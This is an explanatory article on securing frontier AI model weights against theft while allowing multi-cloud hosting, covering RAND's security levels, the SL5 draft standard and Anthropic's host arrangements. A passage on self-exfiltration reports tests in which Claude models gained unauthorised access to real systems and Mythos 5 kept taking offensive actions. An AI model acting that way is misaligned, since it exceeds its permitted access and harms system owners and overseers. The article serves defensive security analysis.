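# Workload portability and the security of frontier model weights

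## Model weights, hosts and the kinds of portability

In cloud computing, workload portability is the ability to move programs and data from one provider's machines to another's without rebuilding them. Customers want it so that they can leave a provider that raises its prices or fails them, and governments want it so that public services do not depend on one foreign company. In artificial intelligence, the workload may be the model itself. But the developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, and some governments want to keep the model files from being copied, and the usual advice is to hold them in a few well-guarded places. How much portability conflicts with security depends on what is moved and who holds it afterwards.

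### What weights are and why a copy matters

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further to make a different one.

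Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that have both since been superseded. It put the computing cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would need the architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, as well as the weights, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

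To run a model, a machine turns the text of a request into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, and passes the result through each following layer in turn until it produces one token of the answer. It repeats this for each token. The weights have to stay in working memory throughout, because fetching them from elsewhere each time would be far too slow. Encryption protects a file on a disk, but ordinary chips cannot calculate with encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the machine decrypts the weights first.

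A model's host is whoever operates the machines it runs on. The host may be the developer, a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, or a customer with its own data centre. The host's identity matters because a host that runs a model in the ordinary way possesses the weights, regardless of who owns them under the contract.

Most users never have access to the weights. They send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the developer can cut them off. Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, as Euronews reported in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Users lost the service and, without a copy of the weights, could not keep running the models themselves.

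A copy of the weights has no such switch. Bengio and colleagues note that if a developer regrets publishing weights, download sites can remove the files, which hinders casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has the model. The same is true of leaked weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, "and arguably two", citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Before the leaks, Meta had shared its model with selected outside researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with selected early customers. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. The public record to that date therefore shows leaks but no confirmed break-ins, though a successful state operation might well never become public.

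Containment is the policy of keeping weights only in places and hands that their developer or a government has approved. The policy suits weights fairly well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with the know-how for building models, which exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even if containment of weights succeeded completely, a rival could therefore still learn the methods and train its own model.

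### Who might take weights

Criminals are the most numerous candidates. They might sell a stolen model, extort its developer or run it for fraud.

Insiders already have access, as the developer's employees or contractors or as a host's staff. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the feasibility of many attacks, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes people who obtain remote IT jobs under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The stolen material included hardware designs and training software, not model weights, but the case shows that insiders can take valuable files.

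States have the most means of obtaining model weights, since they can hack, recruit insiders and use legal or physical force on their own soil. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic as able to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic's August risk report had placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its current safeguards.

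The last candidate is the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines self-exfiltration as a model copying itself, or enabling its own continued operation, outside the provider's controlled environment. The closest public evidence comes from security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for the tests, reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic judged that the models were trying to solve their exercises throughout, so none of this was an escape attempt. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive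 actions. A model with that disposition could endanger weights if its task led it to them.

Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, is the aim of keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to more states or groups. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short brief for people who might work on the problem, lists the outcomes that non-proliferation is supposed to prevent: a terrorist uses a model without safety training to make a biological weapon; a state or company takes a model capable of improving itself, builds a superintelligence from it and loses control; a government uses a stolen model for surveillance and military power and makes its rule permanent; or a rogue AI copies itself and spreads. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they assume models of very different strength.

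A more modest version of the worry needs fewer assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain its developer. How much harm this adds depends on the capabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can already download. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, led the best open-weight models by less than one year. On that estimate, containing a given model delays access to comparable capabilities by months rather than preventing it permanently, though the delay may still matter a good deal if defenders use it.

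### Four kinds of portability

People use the word "portability" for at least four arrangements, and these differ in whether a new party comes to hold the weights.

In a multi-cloud deployment, a developer moves its own model from one cloud company to another, or extends it to an additional one. The new company becomes a host and so holds the weights, but the developer chose that company, can negotiate security terms with it and can later withdraw the model.

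Cloud switching is a separate kind of portability, in which a customer moves its data and software from one cloud provider to another. A hospital, for example, could move its records and appointments program to a competing provider without anyone transferring model weights. If the program calls a closed model through an API, it can keep doing so after the move, or the hospital can choose another model. The hospital can buy the same model through the new provider only if the developer has already deployed it there. If the hospital has paid for fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on the hospital's own data, it can take that data but normally not the resulting weights. The developer will normally keep those weights, even if the hospital thinks of them as its own, because they contain nearly all of the developer's model.

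With on-premises hosting, a closed model runs on machines that a customer or government controls. That customer or government then holds the weights, unless a technical barrier prevents it, and the developer has much less say over the guards, the administrators and the building. Location alone does not determine who the host is. An American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law, but its European customers are still not the host.

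Finally, a continuity guarantee is a promise that service will continue if the provider withdraws, goes bankrupt or is ordered to stop. A guarantee of long notice, or of help moving to a different model, doesn't require transferring the weights to anyone. A stronger guarantee would work like software escrow, in which a supplier deposits its source code with an agent who releases it if the supplier fails. For a model, this would give a new party the weights from the day of the deposit, before any failure. Encrypting the deposit helps, but the security of the weights then depends on whoever keeps the key.

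The common scale of openness does not capture these differences. Bengio and colleagues describe levels of access that run from fully closed models, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights and full publication, and they place Anthropic's Claude 4 at the API level. The scale describes what users can do with a model but not how many hosts it has, and a model at the API level may have one host or ten.

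### The argument for few hosts

The alleged conflict between portability and security runs as follows.

1. A model runs only where its weights are in memory, so each additional host receives at least one more copy.
2. Each host brings its own administrators, suppliers and buildings, often a different type of accelerator (the chip that does the heavy computation) with different software, and sometimes another country's laws and intelligence services.
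3. A thief needs only one copy and can go for the least protected.
4. No one can recall a stolen copy.
5. Each additional host therefore raises the chance of a permanent loss, and the number of hosts should stay small.

RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack weights supports the second and third steps. It includes attacks through extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, vendors with access to information, and devices in other locations. RAND also warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. *AI Security Priorities* notes that RAND's priority measures include reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems, and a new host usually raises that number. However, the catalogue lists possible routes, drawn largely from attacks on other kinds of systems, and does not measure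 how much risk a second or third host adds.

Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With one host the yearly risk of a loss is 2 per cent; with five it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one of the five is careless and has a 10 per cent chance of a loss, the total rises to about 17 per cent, more than half of it due to that host. Real risks are not independent in this way, because hosts share some threats, such as a corrupt employee at the developer or a flaw in software that the developer installs everywhere. These threats exist even with one host, so adding hosts hardly increases that part of the risk.

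The argument also depends on a host being able to copy the weights on its machines. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running a program in a hardware-isolated area of a chip, where the machine's operator cannot read the program's memory. If it works as intended, a developer could add a host without adding a party able to take the weights.

### The argument for being able to leave

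Dependence on one host is also a risk. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the brief shutoff of American frontier models in 2026 increased Europe's interest in AI sovereignty. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* that Austria had urged the EU to explore hosting the company. In August, TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reported that three in four European businesses fear such a cut-off as much as a ransomware attack. That figure covers American technology in general and doesn't measure how likely a cut-off is.

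All of this is about losing a service, which security specialists call a failure of availability, whereas theft of weights is a failure of confidentiality. An advocate of containment could therefore accept the European complaint in full and reply that it has no bearing on theft.

But the ability to leave can also protect confidentiality. A developer tied to one cloud company must accept that company's security and has little leverage to improve it. If the host suffers a breach, changes owners or comes under pressure from a hostile government, a developer with an alternative can move the weights out and have the old copies deleted. The calculation above varied the number of hosts and held the risk at each one fixed, but a developer that can choose among hosts and drop a careless one may lower the risk at each. Leaving does not undo a theft that has already happened, and the developer needs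 a way to check that the old host deleted its copies.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile for developers than for customers. A developer can adapt its software to a second cloud's chips in advance and send the weights only when it needs to move, so it doesn't have to keep a copy there beforehand. A customer that fears being cut off can't wait until then to get the weights, because a provider ordered to stop serving it would probably not be allowed to send them.

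## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

The risk another host adds depends on how well it guards its copy of the weights, and against which attackers. The usual terms for both come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which grades attackers by their resources and defences by the attackers they should stop.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors, the ways someone might reach and copy weights, into nine categories: running unauthorised code, abusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, reaching protected data or networks by unusual means such as eavesdropping, gaining physical access, working through suppliers, and human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted employees). Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer with excellent software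 security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

RAND defined five operational capacities for attackers (OC1 to OC5), each a rough ceiling on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both sets of definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Capacity | Resources for one operation | Who this includes | Matching level |
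|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 can likely stop these attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority targets | SL2 can likely stop most of these |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop these |
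| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most of these |

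The wording weakens towards the bottom of the table. Nobody promises that SL5 works, only that a reasonable person could claim it does.

To assign defences to security levels, RAND asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attacks was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. A defence against an attack first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

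RAND puts insiders in the same attacker category as criminal syndicates, OC3, because defending against either costs about the same. SL2 therefore does not cover insiders, so a host at SL2 is in effect trusting its own administrators. RAND published the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard. European law sets a separate security goal for developers.

### What another host has to match

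At SL3, weights may exist only in a small number of centrally managed locations, though RAND gives no figure. Each additional full copy, for example to open a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The rule permits a second or even a tenth host, but the developer has to control and monitor the copy there as closely as the original. The machines that store the weights also can't serve other organisations, and any cloud network has to be one reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is Amazon's GovCloud, a separate service for government workloads, rather than Amazon's standard cloud.

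The limits on people are harder to divide among hosts. At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights under output limits, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. These limits seem to apply to the model as a whole. If so, ten hosts that each let three administrators copy the weights would bring the total to 30, ten over the limit. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

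RAND also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at SL3, and that third parties should never have access to the protected setup at SL4. A cloud company is a third party in the ordinary sense, so a developer using one at these levels would have to use technical means to keep the company's staff out or run that part of the site itself.

Hardened interfaces reduce the need to trust people. A user reaches the weights through a program that accepts and returns text, or that supports a particular kind of training without revealing the weights, rather than by opening the file. At SL4, every connection to the outside passes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. A developer can design such an interface once and install it many times, which makes it cheaper to replicate than a guarded building. But a host with a different accelerator needs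 different software alongside the weights, and that software needs its own review. RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much outside code.

Limits on outbound data work because model weights are much larger than the answers a model sends. Some frontier models exceeded a terabyte in 2024, whereas an answer is a few kilobytes, so copying the weights over a connection sized for answers would be very slow. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit on all the connections out of a protected setup, which together might carry no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights in a year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years. A thief may not need a full copy, however, because a model works fairly well with its weights stored at lower precision, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises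 assuming that the effective size is at least ten times smaller. With a tenfold reduction, a limit calculated from the full size would allow the theft in two years.

RAND's limit applies to each protected setup separately, so ten hosts could together release half the weights in a year. A thief who had compromised all ten would have the effective model in about ten weeks, though few attackers could do that unnoticed. To keep the original margin, a developer would have to divide one allowance among the ten hosts, giving each half a per cent of the weights a year.

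Even the undivided allowance of 5 per cent of a terabyte a year is small. It equals 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (roughly 400 tokens) a second, and a busy commercial site produces far more. This probably explains why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. RAND offers the 5 per cent only as an example and says the threshold needs more research.

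Every building needs its own physical protection. SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines, with guards provided by the developer or a high-end security firm rather than the landlord. SL4 adds a separate room for the developer's hardware, a ban on phones and laptops nearby, and controls that stop any one or two people from entering without further approval. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not provide this isolation, though "a more boutique service" might. SL5 adds armed guards and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

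On confidential computing the experts agreed overwhelmingly: it was the next strategic step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for production on AI chips. For SL4, RAND sets three requirements for the trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area of the chip in which the program runs:

1. The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
2. The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and nothing outside the TEE stores that key.
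3. The TEE runs only signed code that the developer has specified and audited beforehand. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the response, never the weights or the key.

The AI chips of 2024 did not meet the first requirement, and whether current chips do matters most for machines in a customer's own building. The second requirement affects portability because, read literally, it makes an encrypted copy of the weights useless on any other machine. A developer that adds a host therefore has to prepare the weights again for the hardware there. RAND lists confidential computing in addition to the guards, limits and vetting, so a good TEE in a poorly guarded data centre would not meet SL4.

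For SL5, RAND describes two ways to keep weights. One is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, with several people approving each extraction. The other is a sealed, tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no means of outputting the weights. It is modeled on the hardware security module, which guards cryptographic keys while letting people use them. RAND expected every production deployment at SL5 to use such devices, including those on customers' premises. The devices would make a closely guarded model physically portable, because the developer could ship the device with the weights inside. RAND knew of no existing implementation in 2024, and it left open how one device should pass weights to another.

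### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, published a preliminary draft standard for SL5, the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Government specialists, data-centre companies and security engineers from frontier developers took part. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but notes that being listed does not imply endorsement.

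The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text, fills in details it leaves open and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires diverse technology in certain components but lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay specifies the encryption devices on the lines between sites and requires at least two in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The standard's web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families. NIST is also developing its own overlays for AI systems, which cover model weights among other components.

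The 43 controls cover only part of what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues began with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take years to prepare. Chip makers have to add security features before a design goes into production, so a developer that asks afterwards must wait for a later chip. Shielding against electromagnetic leaks should be included in a building's construction plans. Vetting staff requires investigators, interviews and legal advice in each country. Later versions of the standard will add the measures that organisations can adopt faster.

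Even so, the schedule is tight. The main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts hold, the protection could arrive after the first models that need it.

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" contain the weights and the machines that compute with them, and only tested and signed code runs there. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A developer may have enclaves in several places, but no network may link them directly, and any transfer above the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

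These rules restrict how developers, not just customers, can move weights. Training one model across several sites normally requires exchanging large updates between them, which the limit may make infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues call this an open question. They speculate about carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media and ask for evidence on whether long-distance lines can be secured against states at all.

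The network also has no publicly accessible components, so customers could not reach a model on it through an ordinary API. The draft is meant for models that developers use internally, at a stage when automated research is worth more than sales. Securing such a model this way conflicts little with customers' portability, since it isn't offered to them. To sell a model at SL5, a developer would need something like RAND's sealed devices, which the draft does not provide.

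### Rented and shared data centres

The draft does not require a developer to own its buildings, but its access rules would be difficult for a landlord to accept. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A landlord's electrician or a chip supplier's repair engineer would need a cleared escort throughout the visit, and someone would have to log everything they did.

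Most existing data halls would not meet the construction rules. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and the racks that process the weights need their own electromagnetic shielding. Lines carrying enclave traffic out of the protected area must run through hardened or alarmed conduits even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual rule for secret government facilities.

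A landlord could build to this specification for one tenant. Other tenants might use a different part of the same building, provided that no network path led from their area to the protected one. But they could not share servers with the protected tenant, which RAND already rules out at SL3. Sharing servers is much of what makes ordinary cloud computing cheap and flexible.

At SL5, a developer that wanted to keep a second cloud in reserve would need to have the building, chips and cleared staff ready in advance, as well as adapted software. The reserve would cost nearly as much as the original, and the developer would have to order it years before knowing whether it would be used. Staff may be the hardest part to duplicate. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states and think developers may need government help, which a government might not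 extend to staff at a foreign site.

### How secure developers are now

Lisa Thiergart, first author on the SL5 draft, said in *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and weights, that developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected this to become less common. RAND's benchmark rules out keeping weights on laptops at SL2 and above.

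The most specific published judgement comes from the RAND reviews reported in December 2026, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. That corresponds roughly to SL3 and falls short of SL4. Even SL3 may be too high a rating, because it covers protection against insiders, and Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated ones. But if the reviewers lacked access to Anthropic's internal systems, as the company complained, they may have missed defences as well as gaps.

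Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting research know-how. They based this on how ordinary those measures are, not on inspections. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

If leading developers are at around SL3, a second host has to meet a lower standard than the SL5 draft suggests. A large cloud company may have better guards and a bigger security team than the developer, so the weights could be as safe there as with the developer. RAND advised small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted platforms. But the host cannot fix the developer's weaknesses, which remain wherever the weights are held.

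### Can any level stop a leading state?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others claimed that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. The sceptics have a good case, because a model in use has its weights in memory, a state can work patiently on every employee and supplier, and a written policy covers only the attacks its writers thought of. RAND partly agreed, as it did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

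But a defence can be useful even if it can be broken. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are limited to a handful of top priorities and have budgets up to a hundred times larger. If a developer moves from SL3 to SL4, a state can no longer steal its weights in a routine operation and has to give up some other priority to get them.

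Security measures also slow theft. Under a tight output limit, a thief inside the system needs months or years to copy the weights out, which gives the defender more time to notice. The model also loses value during that time. If the best closed models lead open-weight ones by less than a year, as they did in early 2026, a two-year delay removes most of the advantage of stealing one.

This reply works better for today's commercial models than for the ones that SL5 is meant to protect. A model that can automate AI research might give a rival a decisive lead within months, so a delay would have to prevent theft almost entirely to help. Cost also deters less than the budgets suggest because, as RAND points out, a state that has already built its tools and networks pays far less for each additional attack. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a successful theft. If a system stops 90 per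 cent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

### What guarding weights leaves exposed

A state that cannot get the weights may instead seek the know-how behind them, including methods for training a model, improving it after training and running it efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights". They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months.

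Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A well-equipped rival can use the insight in every model it builds from then on, so the insight may be worth more to that rival than any single set of weights.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts to identify 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. The experts rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. An output limit that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for years would let a page of notes through in seconds.

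The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, dividing a developer's insights so that few people ever hold all of them. They define five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights, and accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. At levels 4 and 5 the restrictions extend to remote work, travel and what staff may publish, and they expect these measures to reduce productivity more than securing weights does.

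Adding a host makes compartmentalisation harder. To run a model well on another company's accelerators, a developer's engineers have to rework the software that makes it fast, often with the chipmaker's help. Methods for making models run fast are among the insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect, and encrypting the weights does not hide what the engineers tell each other.

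## One model on several clouds: Anthropic's deployment

RAND's SL3 allows weights in only a small number of places, whereas Anthropic has moved toward deploying its models in more places. Claude models run on three families of accelerator and are available through the three largest cloud companies, and in 2026 Anthropic also signed with several smaller providers.

### How Claude came to have many hosts

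Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic in 2023, and each sells Claude through its own cloud service. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would get access to one million of Google's TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for its own data centres. Constellation Research's *Anthropic to use Google Cloud TPUs as it diversifies capacity* quotes the company on its strategy of using TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs side by side. Amazon remained its main training partner, with a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips spread across several American data centres.

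A month later, Microsoft began offering Claude through Foundry, its service for AI models, and Anthropic committed to up to one gigawatt of computing capacity on Nvidia systems. Anthropic advertised Claude as the only frontier model on all three leading clouds. It has since committed to running its models on Amazon's Trainium chips for ten years.

The hosts Anthropic added in 2026 are less familiar. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reported a six-year agreement with the newly launched Volta. Kobie (2026), in *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*, described another six-year deal, for 460 megawatts at a single campus. A third provider, Lambda, will supply a Texas data centre for $35 billion, according to the unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source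 says* (2026). Hut 8, formerly focused on cryptocurrency mining, is developing the Texas site, so at least two companies besides Anthropic will have a part in its security.

Not every supplier needs the weights. *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the deal is for work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Frontier models normally run on accelerators, so the Akamai machines may run only the software around Claude. Anthropic has not said publicly which models run at the newer sites, and it may keep the most capable ones off some of them.

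OpenAI, by contrast, used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when they replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and within a week OpenAI had announced a $38 billion, seven-year deal with Amazon. The October agreement still kept OpenAI's API on Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI could spread its computing across providers before it could freely sell its models elsewhere. This difference matters little for the security of the weights, because a host holds the same file whether it runs the model for the developer's own customers or resells access.

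### Why developers spread out

Anthropic runs its models on several clouds mainly because it needs capacity, and a developer short of chips takes them from any supplier that has them. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company's scramble for machines after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, its products for programming and office work.

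A developer whose software works on all three chip families can also save money. It can run each job on the cheapest suitable chip, and it can bargain with each supplier because it could buy from another. Anthropic and Nvidia said they would adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's future chips to Claude, partly to lower the total cost of owning and running the machines.

Of the reasons for using several clouds, resilience is the closest to the worries about cut-offs. If one cloud company has an outage or a shortage of chips, a developer that also uses others can move some of its work to them. Customers gain less than the developer. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon can sign up with Google if Amazon fails, but both services depend on Anthropic, so an order to Anthropic to withdraw a model would affect them equally.

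### What Anthropic promises about the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its most capable models, starting with Claude Opus 4. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two scales are separate. ASL-3 has one part covering misuse and another covering theft. For theft, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

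| Attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorists | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and novel methods |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Insiders who have that access or can request it |
| State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |

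Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limited outbound data, and it called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them over time.

In the standard, Anthropic lists attacks on cloud providers among the ways to reach its weights. It requires its cloud partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including access logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. Partners must also provide "logical separation", which usually means that software, rather than separate hardware, keeps one customer's data from another's. This requirement is looser than RAND's SL3, which rules out shared machines. Anthropic does not publish the results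 of checks on individual partners.

Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, and also any sophisticated insider, defined as someone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it. Anthropic argued that the biological-weapons danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a way around the safeguards than through theft. On this argument, the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little risk. That is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights, but much less so if the thief publishes them, because many people could then have an unguarded model.

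### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

The exclusion matters more for a company with many hosts, as a dispute in November 2025 showed. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which Anthropic sets out its safety commitments, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers to stop. Habryka reasoned as follows:

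1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
2. Anthropic probably has no independent way to verify who enters those buildings.
3. If a senior executive approved it, a team at one of these companies could get unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
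5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against the espionage teams of its own hosts.

A cloud company can sell a model in a region and pass the requests to machines elsewhere, which weakens the first step of the argument. But the argument requires only one suitable data centre, and Amazon and Google certainly run Claude in theirs.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to every cloud environment without exceptions, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company. Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider meaning included 2,000 to 3,000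 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. The two were partly counting different things, since a technician may be able to reach a machine without permission to open the files on it.

They also disagreed about motive. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until models are far more capable. Amazon and Google also have a reason to hold back because they own part of Anthropic and earn money from selling Claude.

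In a more ordinary case, which requires no executive, a foreign intelligence service might recruit one technician at one host. On Karnofsky's reading, ASL-3 does not commit a company to stopping that technician, and every new host adds more people in the same position. The company can then keep its commitment to the letter while the number of people the commitment does not cover grows.

### Changes in 2026

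Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July neither defines "insider" nor mentions the staff of cloud companies. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy includes security close to RAND's SL4 only as an industry-wide recommendation, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that level alone, because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace.

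Under the recommendation, developers that accept a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon host Claude and also build rival models, so Anthropic could stop counting these companies as potential attackers if they joined such a regime, although their technicians would be no harder to bribe.

Anthropic's practical changes went further than its written commitments. In April, it put security ahead of other work, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced how many people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy.

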